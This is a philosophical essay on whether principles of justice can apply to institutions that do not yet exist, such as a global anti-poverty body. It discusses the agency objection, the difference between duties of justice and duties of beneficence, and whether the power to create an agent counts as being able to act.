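# Whether normative principles can be applied to institutions that do not yet exist

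## What it means to apply a principle to an institution that does not exist

Political philosophers often propose principles for institutions that do not exist. Severe poverty is the usual example. Many people believe that the world ought to have a body able to guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and basic medicine, whichever country they live in, but no such body exists. Governments look after their own residents, some well and some badly, charities reach some of the people governments miss, and the United Nations cannot levy taxes. Laura Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, remarks that hardly anyone in the debate disputes that the world lacks institutions able to secure distributive justice globally.

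Philosophers dispute what the "ought" means. Some raise the agency objection, which holds that a principle of justice is empty until an existing agent can carry it out. Others reply that people can build the missing institution and may have a natural duty of justice to do so, which they owe without having promised or joined anything. Most of this debate appears in writing on global justice, where the issue is how far the standards that people apply within a state also hold across borders. The two sides sometimes misunderstand each other because "the principle applies" can mean at least three things.

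### Three senses of "apply"

To apply a principle in the evaluative sense is to use it to judge the world as it is. Someone who believes that nobody should live in severe poverty when others have the means to prevent it may judge the world unjust because millions of people live in such poverty and no institution guarantees them anything. She can make this judgment without identifying who is to blame.

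She may instead mean that a particular government, company or person must do something, such as pay, negotiate or campaign. This is the prescriptive sense, and it requires an agent to whom the requirement applies.

Or she may be thinking of the future body itself. If anyone builds it, she says, it must treat hungry people the same whatever country they live in, and it must hear complaints from those it turns away. Here the principle is a design standard, like a building regulation. A town with no bridge can have a rule that any bridge must carry forty tonnes. Engineers know what the rule means, although it obliges nobody to build a bridge.

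People often run evaluation and prescription together in ordinary speech, partly because the word "requires" can express either. In *Two Kinds of Requirements of Justice*, Nicholas Southwood and Robert Goodin start from a distinction that the philosopher John Broome drew between two senses of the word. "Health requires oxygenated blood" gives a necessary condition. Someone without such blood is not healthy, but it doesn't follow that anybody has done wrong. "The law requires us to pay our taxes" reports a demand, and whoever ignores it has broken the law. Southwood and Goodin find both readings of "justice requires" equally natural.

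A case from the political philosopher David Estlund suggests that the two readings can give different answers. Imagine a society whose racist citizens would fight fully equal civil rights, and would win. Trying to introduce such rights would very probably start a civil war, which would probably destroy even the partial equality that people enjoy now. Equal rights are still a necessary condition of that society's being just, yet it is hard to believe that justice demands their introduction tomorrow. The argument assumes, as Southwood and Goodin state openly, that justice cannot demand what would make things much more unjust overall. Anyone who rejects this assumption can still hold that justice demands introducing equal rights. Even on Southwood and Goodin's view, justice in this case still demands work on the conditions that make equal rights so dangerous.

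When an institution is missing, the world may be unjust even if no existing government is failing in a duty. According to Valentini, principles of global justice that no agent is able to act on can still help people judge the world order unjust, but they do not require anyone to act.

Henry Sidgwick drew a similar line, though less sharply, in his nineteenth-century *Methods of Ethics*. In the narrow sense of "ought", he wrote, a person ought to do only what he can bring about by willing it. In a wider sense, he may judge that the laws and constitution of his country ought to be different, without implying that his own will or anyone else's could change them. Sidgwick thought the wider sense sets a pattern that a person ought, in the narrow sense, to imitate as far as possible. If he is right, the judgement that the world ought to have an anti-poverty body already implies that people ought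 to do what they can to approximate one. This seems to conflict with Southwood and Goodin, but the disagreement may be small, since in a bad enough situation there may be nothing people can do.

The best support for the idea of a design standard comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). Rawls wrote that one may think of an institution either as a possible form of conduct that a system of rules describes, or as what certain people actually do, at a certain time and place, in following those rules. Someone can write down the rules of a parliament before anyone has sat in it. The parliament exists once people regularly hold sessions and vote on bills, each understanding that the others are following the same rules. *Institutions* (2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, shows why this mutual understanding matters by pointing out that two people who merely happened to move pieces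 as the rules of chess prescribe would not yet be playing chess.

Rawls thought that justice and injustice belong primarily to institutions as they actually operate. But he allowed that an institution on paper is just or unjust in a derived sense, when any realisation of it would be so. This is a strict test because it covers every possible realisation. Some rules would be unjust whoever applied them, such as a rule that lets the plaintiff appoint the judge. Many others would work well under honest officials and badly under corrupt ones, so we can conclude little about their justice from the text alone. Rawls also expected designers to consider the tactics that rules encourage. Anyone who sets standards for a future institution therefore has to predict how people will behave under its rules, as well as examine the rules themselves.

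### Institutions that can act and institutions that cannot

In the broad sense that suits this debate, an institution is a lasting system of rules and roles. Rawls's examples range from games and rituals to parliaments, markets and systems of property. Other writers use the word more narrowly. *Social Institutions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deals mainly with organisations and systems of organisations, and warns that rival theories of institutions are often about different but overlapping things. The broad sense has the advantage that it leaves open whether an institution can act.

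Some institutions cannot act on instructions. A wheat market has rules about contracts, weights and payment, and roles for buyers, sellers and brokers, but its price results from thousands of separate trades. If bread becomes too expensive for the poor, telling the market to lower the price is useless, because no one decides on the market's behalf. A central bank, by contrast, has a committee that meets, studies forecasts and votes on an interest rate, and its staff carry out the decision, so people can sensibly tell the bank to do something else.

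The bank is a group agent. Miriam Ronzoni and Laura Valentini, in *Global Justice and the Role of the State*, take their account of agency from Christian List and Philip Pettit, for whom an agent is a system that observers can best interpret as acting on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. A group can be an agent if it has a procedure for reaching decisions and a means of carrying them out. If it can also understand moral reasons and act on them, it is a moral agent and can have duties. Ronzoni and Valentini count many states as moral agents, though weak and failed ones may not qualify, and deny that the market is an agent of any kind. *Five elements of group agency* (2025) adds that a group that has organised itself in the right way, for example with an authorised spokesperson, can make commitments and honour them. A central bank can do this through its governor, whereas the wheat market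 has no one who can commit it to anything.

Philosophers dispute whether group agents are anything over and above their members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example that defenders of group agency rely on. Three colleagues must decide whether to give a lecturer tenure, which requires excellence in teaching, research and administration. Each thinks she is excellent in two of the three, but a different two. If they vote directly on tenure, all three vote no. If they vote on one criterion at a time, she wins each vote two to one, and the committee grants tenure that every member, judging alone, would have refused. Defenders conclude that the committee has reasoned in a way that no member did. Critics answer that the three members did all the reasoning, under a voting rule they had accepted, and that voting rules can produce results that surprise the people who use them.

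The critics may well be right about what exists, but that makes little difference here. Even someone who thinks that only human beings act can direct a principle at the people who hold the bank's offices, whereas the market has no office from which anyone could set the price.

Valentini doubts that the United Nations is integrated enough to be an agent. Even if it is one, she argues, it has nothing like the capacity to bring about global justice, and blaming it for failing would be like blaming a two-year-old for failing to lift a piano. So an existing body may not be an agent, or may be one that is too weak for the task.

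The addressee of a principle is the agent who is supposed to act on it. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Bill Wringe distinguishes the addressee from whoever bears the obligation. Small children at the theatre ought not to make a lot of noise, but the addressees are their parents, who have the different task of keeping the children quiet. His political example is Germany in 1945. One might hold that the German people had a responsibility to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice under the laws that those members had broken. But after the defeat there was no collective agent to do this, and no individual can hold anyone legally liable without a working legal system. Wringe suggests that individual Germans were still the addressees, and that their task was to organise themselves so that a state with just courts could come about.

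The theatre example shows that a principle can apply to someone who cannot personally perform the act it requires. It does not prove the claim Wringe wants to defend, that a crowd without any organisation can bear an obligation, since children, unlike a crowd, are individuals.

Caring about a cause does not make someone an addressee either. *The agents of justice* (Hickey, Meijers and colleagues, 2021) separates the question of who must bring justice about from the question of what justice consists in, and separates responsibility from commitment. A government may be responsible for cutting its country's emissions and not intend to do so, while Greta Thunberg, the climate campaigner, is committed to the cuts but perhaps not responsible for them. Similarly, the loudest supporters of an unbuilt institution often have no power to set it up.

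### What people can demand and what they can only ask for

Once a principle has an addressee, it still matters what kind of duty the addressee has. Valentini illustrates two kinds of duty with two stories about the same two people. In one, Jenny runs a company that delivers food to disabled people, and Carl has paid for the deliveries and depends on them entirely. Jenny owes him the food, and he can insist on it. If she refuses, the state may make her deliver. Morally speaking, the resources that go into feeding him are already his.

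In the other story, Jenny is travelling abroad and comes across Carl, who is poor and malnourished. It would be wrong for her to ignore him. But anything she gives him is hers, so he can ask for it but not demand it, and he ought to be grateful if she helps. Anyone who forced her to help would wrong her to some degree, although Valentini accepts that force may sometimes be justified on balance.

The duty to the customer is one of justice, and the duty to the stranger is one of beneficence. Carl may need food just as much in both stories, but his standing to claim it differs. A duty of beneficence can therefore be weighty, although Valentini thinks justice is more stringent when the same amount is at stake.

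Valentini notes that the traveller's story stipulates that Jenny is entitled to what she carries. Many people who want a global anti-poverty body would reject this stipulation because they think the present division of wealth between countries is unjust. If so, part of what Jenny has may belong to Carl, and her gift looks more like a repayment. The example is therefore less neutral than it seems, since whether it describes the real relation between rich and poor countries depends partly on the principles whose scope is in dispute.

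It matters whether the duty to create a missing institution is one of justice or of beneficence. If the poor have a right that others build the anti-poverty body, they may demand it, and someone may rightly press the unwilling to contribute. If the duty rests only on beneficence, rich states may still act wrongly by refusing, but the poor have no standing to insist. In his 2005 speech on poverty in Trafalgar Square, Nelson Mandela called ending poverty "an act of justice", not charity, presumably to claim this standing for the poor.

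### Realists, and the questions in dispute

Realists in this debate doubt that a norm amounts to much when no power enforces it. They see a right without courts or police as closer to a wish. This doubt is easy to confuse with the agency objection. Suppose a rich government promises grain to a poor one and no court can hold it to the promise. The agency objection does not apply, because an able agent exists, but the realist is still doubtful. Sidgwick denied that "ought" merely means that a person who breaks the rule will be penalized. A realist can agree with him about the meaning of the word and still maintain that rules without penalties change very little. This last claim is empirical, and the historical record can test it.

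Moral realism is a different view, that there are moral facts which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. A moral realist may believe it is a fact that the world ought to have an anti-poverty body, and may or may not share the doubt about power. Southwood and Goodin also discuss a "realism constraint", on which principles of justice must not require more of people than their deep and widespread motives give us reason to expect. This constraint concerns human motivation and does not address enforcement.

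Three questions remain. Must an agent able to carry out a principle exist before the principle can require anyone to act? If no such agent exists, who must create one? And which standards can people set for an institution while it exists only as rules on paper? All three arise in the recent proposal for an international agency to monitor compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems.

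## The objection that a principle needs an existing agent able to carry it out

The agency objection draws on an old idea that justice requires someone with the power to keep order. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that people with no common power over them have no law, and that without law there is no injustice. He reasoned that someone who keeps his side of a bargain first puts himself at the other party's mercy if nobody can make her keep hers. Once a sovereign punishes cheats, people can act justly without taking that risk.

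Even so, Hobbes thought that people could have some obligations before any sovereign existed. Pomona College's *Hobbes on justice* cites a passage of *Leviathan* in which he says that covenants people make out of fear in the state of nature oblige them. Since he also defined injustice as breaking a covenant, it seems that people without a state could still treat one another unjustly. Later writers have mostly adopted his other claim, about the need for a sovereign.

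### Justice and the sovereign state

In *The Problem of Global Justice*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (2005) applied Hobbes's claim to the whole world. He wrote that if Hobbes is right, "the idea of global justice without a world government ...".

Nagel combines a claim about ability with a claim about what people owe one another. The first is that socio-economic justice presupposes a system of law backed by a monopoly of force. Pavel Dufek (2013), in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state*, reports that Nagel treats a state-like body as an "enabling condition" of justice. The second is that a state coerces its citizens in their own name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities its laws produce. No institution has this relationship with everyone on earth. The second claim is separate from the agency objection because it would still hold if there were a very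 capable global charity.

Nagel thinks some duties cross borders. People everywhere have basic human rights, states must observe limits on war, and the better-off have a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme suffering. But he denies that inequality between countries is unjust in the way inequality within a country can be. He also denies that justice requires people to create a shared society in which that inequality would become unjust. The Inquirer's *When the global economic order favors the rich* quotes a passage in which he allows that everyone may have a right to live in a just society, but adds that "we do not have an obligation to live in a just society with everyone". He expects effective supranational bodies to come first, probably without legitimacy, and demands for fairness to follow.

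Christian Barry and Valentini (2009), in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*, doubt that a single coercer makes such a difference. If coercion needs justification because it limits people's control over their own lives, then border controls and trade rules need it too, even though many governments uphold them rather than a central authority. They also reject the idea that officials owe a justification only to people they already believe they owe one to, which would let a government escape criticism by thinking less of the people it coerces.

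The economist Amartya Sen (2017), in *Ethics and the Foundation of Global Justice*, argues that Nagel has the order wrong. Hobbes and his successors were looking for good reasons to have a state. Anyone who says that a state would help people pursue justice must already have some idea of what justice is. The American revolutionaries of 1776 appealed to inalienable rights, and the French of 1789 to the rights of man, before either group had the constitution that these ideas were meant to shape.

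Sen's examples show that people can judge a regime unjust before they have an institution to put it right. They show less about duties, because the Congress that issued the American declaration was itself a body able to act, so the Americans already had someone to carry out their principle.

The twentieth-century writers Kenneth Waltz and Bernard Williams often appear beside Hobbes in this debate. Waltz, a theorist of international relations, described world politics as anarchy, meaning that states have no government above them and must each look after themselves. Barry and Valentini list him among the realists who treat international affairs as free of morality. But Waltz's theory concerns how states tend to behave, and someone can accept it without concluding that states have no duties. Williams, a philosopher, called the securing of order and safety the "first" political question because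 people cannot take up any other until they have answered it. His claim is about sequence, since a country coming out of a civil war may need a ceasefire before it can return stolen land, but the people who lost the land may have a just claim to it throughout.

### Rights and the agents who must honour them

Onora O'Neill (2004) argues in *Global Justice* that people do not take the rights of the poor seriously unless they match them with obligations, and that those obligations must be feasible for whoever has to carry them out. If a hungry woman has a right to food, somebody has to grow, pay for and deliver it. Saying that the "international community" must do so does not identify anyone able to do it.

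Naming states as the agents is better, but O'Neill thinks it may be the wrong answer. A state's main responsibilities are to maintain itself and to look after its own inhabitants. The states that have secured some justice beyond their borders have generally been imperial ones, and her examples are Rome, Britain and America. She therefore sees a tension, perhaps an incoherence, in theories on which everyone on earth has claims of justice but the job of meeting them falls to states, which exist to serve particular populations.

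Her conclusion is milder than Nagel's. She wants theorists to consider a greater range of possible agents. They seem to have been slow to do so. Hickey and colleagues still complained in 2021 that in most discussions, writers either assume, often without saying so, that the government bears the duty or speak vaguely of what "we" must do. Hickey and colleagues add that capacity is only one of several grounds for holding an agent responsible, along with an office it holds, a past wrong it committed, a benefit it drew from injustice and its membership of a group. An oil company may be the only organisation with lorries in a famine region, but a distant government that caused the famine may have the heavier duty.

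*Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* disputes O'Neill's account of what makes a right claimable. O'Neill holds that people can claim a right only if they can identify who has the matching duty. The article argues that claimability depends on more than this, and that her objection therefore applies more naturally to abstract rights than to welfare rights. Someone with a right to "a decent life" is unsure what to ask for even when she knows which minister is responsible. She would know what to ask for if she had a right to a daily ration of grain. If the article is correct, vagueness can be as much of an obstacle as a missing agent, and proposals for new institutions may have either problem.

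### What a principle has to specify

O'Neill asks who will honour a right. Saladin Meckled-Garcia, in *On the Very Idea of Cosmopolitan Justice* (2008), makes the stronger claim that a principle of justice without a clear agent is not a principle at all. Barry and Valentini quote his four conditions for a principle of justice. It must set out perfect duties about distribution, specify a clear agent to perform them, specify that agent's sphere of action, and serve an appropriate value by guiding the agent's actions.

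A perfect duty leaves its bearer no choice about what to do or for whom. If a law obliges a city council to offer a room tonight to every family sleeping on the city's streets, the council is the agent, its sphere of action is housing within the city, and the value is shelter. The council cannot fulfil the duty by housing half the families or by giving money to a hospital. By contrast, the principle that nobody's prospects in life should depend on her country of birth specifies a value but no agent, sphere or particular act.

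The fourth condition is the least obvious. Meckled-Garcia thinks we have to ask what goods a given kind of agent can secure, and what burdens it can justifiably carry for others. It is not enough that the world would be better if people's prospects were more equal. Different kinds of agent will therefore have different principles. For example, a parent should not treat her children as a tax office treats taxpayers, even if both aim to be fair.

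Meckled-Garcia's argument against global distributive justice depends on the kind of agent that distribution needs. People's shares of wealth change constantly as they work, trade, marry and die, so somebody must keep adjusting their rights and duties to maintain a just pattern. He calls this "direct redistributive control on an ongoing basis". A state has this control through its taxes and its laws of property and contract. He says states dealing with one another can only agree to rules or refuse, and try to persuade other states.

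In *International law and the limits of global justice*, Meckled-Garcia (2011) argues that social justice needs a special kind of governing authority, and that international law cannot be one because it is statist. On this view, a principle of distributive justice for all human beings does not apply without a global agent. He accepts that other moral principles hold across borders.

These critics most often have in mind Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that Rawls meant it for a single society, and that Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge extended it to the world, arguing that international trade and its rules are also a scheme of cooperation. Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls, answered that a global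 difference principle would be "without both agency and object", meaning that no legal person could implement it and no legal system existed for it to regulate.

Freeman's complaint about the object is less persuasive than his complaint about agency. The world has no single legal system, but it has trade treaties, a widening system of intellectual property, and lending institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, all of which a principle could regulate. On agency, Freeman pointed out that each nation would have to calculate how its many decisions affected the worst-off people in the world, which he thought neither feasible nor desirable. Barry and Valentini reply that nobody asks this of agents within a country. Supporters of a domestic difference principle want the country to change the rules under which households and departments act, without each of them having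 to calculate its effect on the poorest. Governments could likewise negotiate shared rules without each running the calculation alone.

### Whether duties of justice have to be perfect

Barry and Valentini object to one of Meckled-Garcia's four conditions, the one about perfect duties. An imperfect duty leaves open how to fulfil it and whom to help. Their example, from an earlier book by O'Neill, is the duty to help the needy. I must do something for some needy person, but I may give money, volunteer or campaign, and no particular person can insist that I choose her. They expect many duties of global justice to be imperfect for now, because these are duties to change policies, reform institutions and create new agents.

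Barry and Valentini use the history of voting rights as an example. Many societies once restricted the vote to men or to certain classes. This was plainly unjust, and most people today would say that those who lived under the restriction ought to have reformed it. The duty to reform fell on the population as a whole, and nobody could have worked out exactly what each person had to do. If only perfect duties can be duties of justice, they had no duty of justice to extend the vote, which Barry and Valentini find absurd.

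The example works against the condition it attacks but does less damage to the rest of the argument. The societies in question usually had a legislature that could have extended the vote by passing a law, so Meckled-Garcia can say that the legislature was the clear agent, with a perfect duty to do so. The citizens' looser duties would then be duties to press it to act. Barry and Valentini have a better test, a case in which no able agent exists. In some weak or failed states, after war or misrule, nobody can significantly advance equality. Barry and Valentini take it as obvious that demands for equality still apply there. Few people would say that a warlord's victims lose their claims of justice when the state's institutions collapse.

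A defender of perfect duties could grant that these people had moral duties to seek reform but deny that these were duties of justice. The distinction matters because, as with Jenny and Carl, it settles whether people may demand reform, as women who campaigned for the vote believed they could, or only ask for it.

Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what justice is. Hickey and colleagues contrast theorists who think of it as a pattern in how things are distributed with those who think of it as a set of rules. On the pattern view, anyone who moves the distribution closer to the right one makes the world more just, whether or not it was their job. On the rule view, only people bound by the rules can make the world more just, and they do it by following them. Theorists who hold the rule view therefore naturally demand a clear agent, while those who hold the pattern view treat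 a missing agent as a reason to look for others who can help.

### Why only a world state would do

Helena de Bres (2013), in *Disaggregating Global Justice*, states the objection more carefully than its earlier defenders. She accepts that relations across borders can give rise to claims of distributive justice. Her target is the idea that one principle should govern the "global basic structure", meaning the whole of the world's political and economic arrangements taken together. The missing agent argument runs as follows:

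- **1.1** A principle of justice guides action only if it specifies an agent, or a set of agents, capable of implementing it.
- **1.2** Only a world state could implement substantive principles of distributive justice for the whole global order.
- **1.3** A world state is neither feasible nor desirable.
- **1.4** Such principles therefore fail to guide action.
- **1.5** Failure to guide action is, at the very least, a serious count against a principle of distributive justice.

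She concludes that these principles are seriously deficient in one important respect. This is weaker than Meckled-Garcia's claim that they are not principles.

Premise 1.2 depends on the size of the task. De Bres takes her examples from Darrel Moellendorf, who defends a global difference principle and a global principle of equal opportunity. The equal opportunity principle would require that people with equal talents have equal chances of income, health, education, housing and much else, wherever they start in life. Somebody would have to adjust every part of the global order to fit a single pattern and then keep adjusting it, since each change in one person's position alters what fairness requires for others.

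States manage something like this at home, and de Bres traces their ability to three features, which she calls unity, supremacy and comprehensiveness. A state is unified because it acts as one body, so its tax office and courts do not have to negotiate agreements with each other. It is supreme because people within its territory recognise it as the final authority, which lets it assign rights and duties directly. It is comprehensive because this authority covers everyone there and every aspect of their common life, so if a new land tax hurts tenants, the same body can change the rent laws.

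In world politics no agent has all of these. States are supreme in that no political authority stands above them, but there are many of them, and none has authority over all the people and activities in the world. De Bres agrees with Freeman that the problems of coordination look insurmountable if states try to do the job together, each adjusting its own conduct and urging others to do the same.

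She observes that the measures cosmopolitans propose in practice are either within the powers of existing agents or adequate to the principle, but not both. To bring about global equality of opportunity, for example, Moellendorf recommended modestly looser immigration rules in rich countries and a worldwide programme of teaching English. Governments could carry out these measures, but neither would bring the world anywhere near equal opportunity.

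Dufek reaches a similar view of premise 1.2 by another route. Beitz, Pogge and others say that one can believe in the equal moral standing of all human beings without wanting a world state. Dufek agrees that the two ideas are distinct, but argues that only a global body with coercive power is likely to secure full equality or the complete list of human rights for everybody. He thinks people who do not want such a body should lower their aims.

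De Bres barely defends premise 1.3 because she thinks very few people reject it. Rawls held that distance and differences of culture and language made a world state unworkable. Kant, as Dufek reads him, saw that only a world republic with coercive power could fully secure rights, but feared it would become a despotism and settled for a league of states. However, Dufek lists several recent defenders of world government, and the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable in the long run.

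Premise 1.3 also limits what the argument can show. If 1.1 required the capable agent to exist today, de Bres would not need 1.3, since nobody disputes that there is no world state today. She needs it because she is also considering agents that people might create. Elsewhere in the article, she writes that no agent "we currently see, or would want to see" could feasibly comply with the duty to alter the global basic structure. Her argument therefore does not apply to a principle whose missing agent people could create and would have reason to want.

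The anti-poverty body may be such a case. De Bres sets aside the humanitarian duty to help everyone reach a minimally decent life, with enough food, shelter, education and healthcare, and discusses only distributive justice beyond that. She adds that rearranging the global order to guarantee everyone a minimum of capabilities would also be extraordinarily difficult. Whether the body is such a case therefore depends largely on how the proposer describes its task. A body that buys and delivers grain needs far less power than one that manages the world economy so that nobody needs such aid.

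### Whether justice has to guide action

Someone could accept 1.1 to 1.4 but reject premise 1.5. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), G. A. Cohen defended the view that what justice requires does not depend on whether anyone can understand or comply with it. On this view, if nobody can carry out a principle, that may be regrettable, but it is no evidence that the principle is false.

One of De Bres's two answers concerns the function of principles of justice. Rawls thought their function was to make well-ordered cooperation possible. Some consequentialists think they are rules of thumb that spare people from working out the best action from first principles every time. On either view, a principle that nobody can follow fails to serve its function. Cohen's supporters may reply that justice has no function. De Bres finds this mysterious, since it is hard to grasp what distributive justice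 would be if it had nothing to do with how human beings live. She also thinks this view would cut justice off from solving real problems.

Her other answer appeals to publicity, a requirement that many liberals accept. People who live under shared institutions should be able to understand the principles behind those institutions and to tell, at least in clear cases, when somebody violates those principles. Respect for people as self-governing adults supports this requirement. De Bres infers that principles must be ones that human agents can grasp and implement in a way that others can check.

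Publicity gives a reason to want principles that people can grasp and check, but it doesn't show that someone must be able to implement them. For example, a passenger can understand the rule that a ship must carry a lifeboat seat for everyone aboard, and can count the seats and see that there are too few, even if nobody on board can build another lifeboat.

De Bres's argument from purpose is better, but it supports less than it seems to. Sen points out that opponents of slavery didn't need to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like, only that the world would be far less unjust without slavery. A standard can help people with real problems by ranking the available options, even when none of them meets it. So Cohen's opponents can insist that justice has a practical purpose and still allow principles that nobody can currently fulfil. But if a principle is too remote even to help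 people choose between two trade treaties, de Bres's complaint stands. She develops that worry in a companion argument about missing content.

### Principles for single regimes

De Bres still holds that justice extends across borders, but she proposes separate principles for different parts of world politics, such as trade, finance or climate policy. She says the missing agent argument does not apply to these principles, because decentralised authority is a problem only "when one is trying to do so much".

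De Bres's example, taken from Aaron James, is the World Trade Organization. Its members have no tax office and cannot command one another, but they can look at how the trade rules have affected each country and amend them over successive rounds of negotiation to make the distribution fairer. They can do this by changing their own conduct, making moral arguments and imposing sanctions without a central enforcer. The task suits their powers because it covers one kind of activity and a known set of participants. The agents she thinks can act on narrow principles include diplomats, domestic regulators, companies and campaigning organisations. She writes that adjusting the terms of such regimes is something these agents "in fact already do".

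Nagel saw the same organisation as only states bargaining over their interests. The disagreement is partly about facts. De Bres's argument needs only that members are able to make their rules fairer, and the fact that they revise the rules shows this, although it does not show that they are inclined to make them fairer.

One weakness of de Bres's proposal is that nobody would be responsible for the combined effect of separate regimes. Rawls observed that a long run of transactions, each fair in itself, can produce an unfair result because small advantages accumulate. Barry and Valentini make the same point about dealings between countries, and it seems to hold between regimes as well. A country might get reasonable terms on trade, reasonable terms on debt and a reasonable share of the cost of cutting emissions, and still be overwhelmed by the three together. De Bres would probably answer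 that the alternative is worse. She argues that a single authority could take on a vast task, but many weak agents can manage only small ones.

The World Trade Organization already exists, and de Bres says less about areas where states have not yet set up a regime. Her reasoning seems to apply there too. The members were suitable agents because their powers fit the task, and states that can rewrite the rules of an existing organisation can often found another of similar scope. Governments created the trade regime itself by treaty.

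### A weak version and a strong version

Writers on both sides say that a principle needs an agent "capable" of acting on it, but the word can mean two things. On the weak version of the objection, a principle applies only if some agent, alone or with others, can do something towards fulfilling it. On the strong version, an agent able to fulfil it must exist now.

Barry and Valentini accept the weak version, which rules out very little. It excludes a principle that people who died in past famines should have had more to eat, because nobody can now do anything for them. A principle of global equality passes unless no change to any rule on trade, migration or natural resources could help. Barry and Valentini point out that a critic who relies on the weak version has to prove that no existing agent can advance the principle by any means. Freeman's worry about nations and their calculations shows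 only that one means would fail.

Meckled-Garcia needs something close to the strong version. He requires a clear agent able to perform the whole duty, so partial reforms by many states do not satisfy him. But the strong version excludes principles that hardly anyone wants to give up. Barry and Valentini suggest that in the United States of 1800 there may have been no set of agents who could have fully achieved racial equality in the short term, even acting together. The strong version would imply that principles of racial equality did not apply then, even though slaveholders could have freed the people they held. It would also let governments escape demands of justice by abolishing the offices that could meet them.

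Barry and Valentini distinguish unwillingness to act on a principle from inability to do so. Very few white Americans of the period could be expected to act on racial equality, but Barry and Valentini hold that such unwillingness does not determine whether a principle applies.

The weak version is also flawed, because it doesn't specify how much an agent must do or whether a partial step is wise. In Estlund's society of violent racists, a law granting full civil rights would be a step towards equality but might start a civil war, so an agent able to pass it would still have to ask whether it would help. Moellendorf's English lessons raise the opposite doubt, since a government could provide them and leave global inequality almost unchanged.

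The two versions differ when a group of governments may be unable to fulfil a principle today but able to set up a body that could fulfil it in ten years. This is enough for the weak version, because founding the body is something they can do towards the principle, but it is not enough for the strong version, read literally. A defender who wants to keep the maxim that "ought" implies "can" without excusing those governments will have to say whether being able to create an agent that could fulfil the principle counts as being able to fulfil it.

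## Whether the power to create an agent counts as being able

Philosophers who think a principle applies only if there is already an agent to carry it out usually appeal to the maxim that "ought" implies "can". They argue that a principle no agent can carry out requires nothing of anyone. Many who reply to this agency objection accept the maxim but disagree about what "can" covers. For example, governments that have no anti-poverty body today, but could set one up within ten years, cannot feed every hungry person this evening, but it is less clear that they are unable to do so at all.

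### Acquiring a capacity in time

Wringe's *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions And Pluralism* starts from a person starving in a drought-stricken part of a failed state. Her neighbours may be starving too, and her government may lack the money, organisation or control of territory to help her. Wringe does not want to say that she has no right to food, because people would then lose the protection of rights when they most need it. He concludes that the matching obligation falls on everyone alive, as an "obligation-bearer of last resort".

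All living people together are not a group agent, so this conclusion is open to the agency objection. As Wringe states it, the objection is that only groups with a certain internal structure can act collectively, and only groups that can act collectively can have collective obligations. He doubts both claims. On some theories of collective action, such as Christopher Kutz's, a group needs very little structure to act together. Wringe also thinks a crowd can have an obligation as long as some agents, typically its members, are answerable for whether the crowd fulfils it.

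Someone might still object that "ought" implies "can" and that only agents can do anything. Wringe replies that a crowd may be a potential agent, able to do whatever it could do if its members organised it. He relies on the general principle that anyone who can acquire the capacity to do something by a certain time can do it, in the only sense of "can" that matters here. Suppose a teacher writes the final exam at the start of a semester. Her students might all fail if they took it that day, but they can pass it, and Wringe thinks those on scholarships have a moral obligation to do so.

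The principle seems right about the students, but whether they can pass depends on when they start studying. A student who hasn't opened a book by the morning of the exam could have passed but no longer can. So an obligation that depends on a capacity someone has yet to acquire first requires them to do something now, such as study. Governments that wait for a famine before they start building an anti-poverty body may likewise be unable to help in time, and be to blame for it.

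The principle is harder to apply to a crowd. The student is already a single agent who can decide to study, whereas a crowd cannot decide to get organised because it cannot yet make decisions. Its members have to organise it, and each of them depends on the others. Governments are better placed, since each can already make decisions and they have embassies, conferences and treaties for making joint ones. Someone could therefore reject Wringe's claim about everyone alive but accept a similar claim about governments.

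Another difference is that the student herself becomes able to pass, whereas governments that found a body create a new agent that is able. For many principles this doesn't matter. A father who cannot set his daughter's broken leg can still get it set by telephoning a doctor, so his lack of medical training is no excuse if he doesn't call. Likewise, if the principle is that hungry people must have food, governments that can create a body to supply it can do what the principle requires. Other principles require an agent to act in a certain way, for example that a judge must hear both sides. Governments without a court cannot obey that principle themselves. They can only found a court and design it so that its judges will.

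### Unable and unwilling

Many governments that could help found an anti-poverty body are reluctant to do so. Barry and Valentini argue that this reluctance doesn't release them from the relevant principle, just as similar reluctance didn't release white Americans in 1800 from the principle of racial equality. On their view, a principle applies only if some agents have the causal capacity to further its demands, which may include the power to create regulators and courts, but those agents need not be likely to use that capacity. Otherwise people could escape any principle by being stubborn enough, and theorists would be left, in Goodin's words, which Barry and Valentini quote, "mapping without comment the social practices we find around ourselves".

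Estlund (2020) argues in *Precis of Utopophobia* that "will not" does not show "cannot". He is not going to dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he could easily do it. Likewise, a society that will never meet some standard of justice may still be able to meet it. A critic may answer that some people cannot even bring themselves to try. Estlund imagines Bill, who is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish. Nobody thinks this releases Bill from the duty to stop. Nina and Kim have the same excuse, and perhaps every other human being does too. If the excuse fails for Bill, it fails for each of them, however many there are. So a theory of justice may require people to be less selfish even if selfishness is part of human nature.

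The queue is persuasive because each person in it could do the right thing whatever the others did. Founding an institution is different, because one agent's unwillingness can leave another unable to act. Suppose a finance minister joins the queue and says that her parliament refuses to vote the money. Parliament is unwilling, but she may be unable to change that. She may therefore have an excuse that the state, which includes both her and the parliament, does not have.

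### Building and complying

Someone who ought to do two things together does not always have a duty to do one of them alone. In *Prime Justice*, Estlund (2017) illustrates this with Professor Procrastinate, a character whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also discuss. The professor ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. He could do both, but if he accepts, he will not write the review. Perhaps he ought to decline so that the editor can ask someone else.

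Estlund makes the same point about institutions. Even if justice requires a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, it does not follow that the society ought to build them when people would not comply. For example, governments might sign a treaty to create an anti-poverty body and then withhold the money. If charities had closed their own programmes because they expected the new body to take over, hungry people would be worse off than before. These governments ought to create the body and fund it, but given that they will not fund it, they may have no duty to create it.

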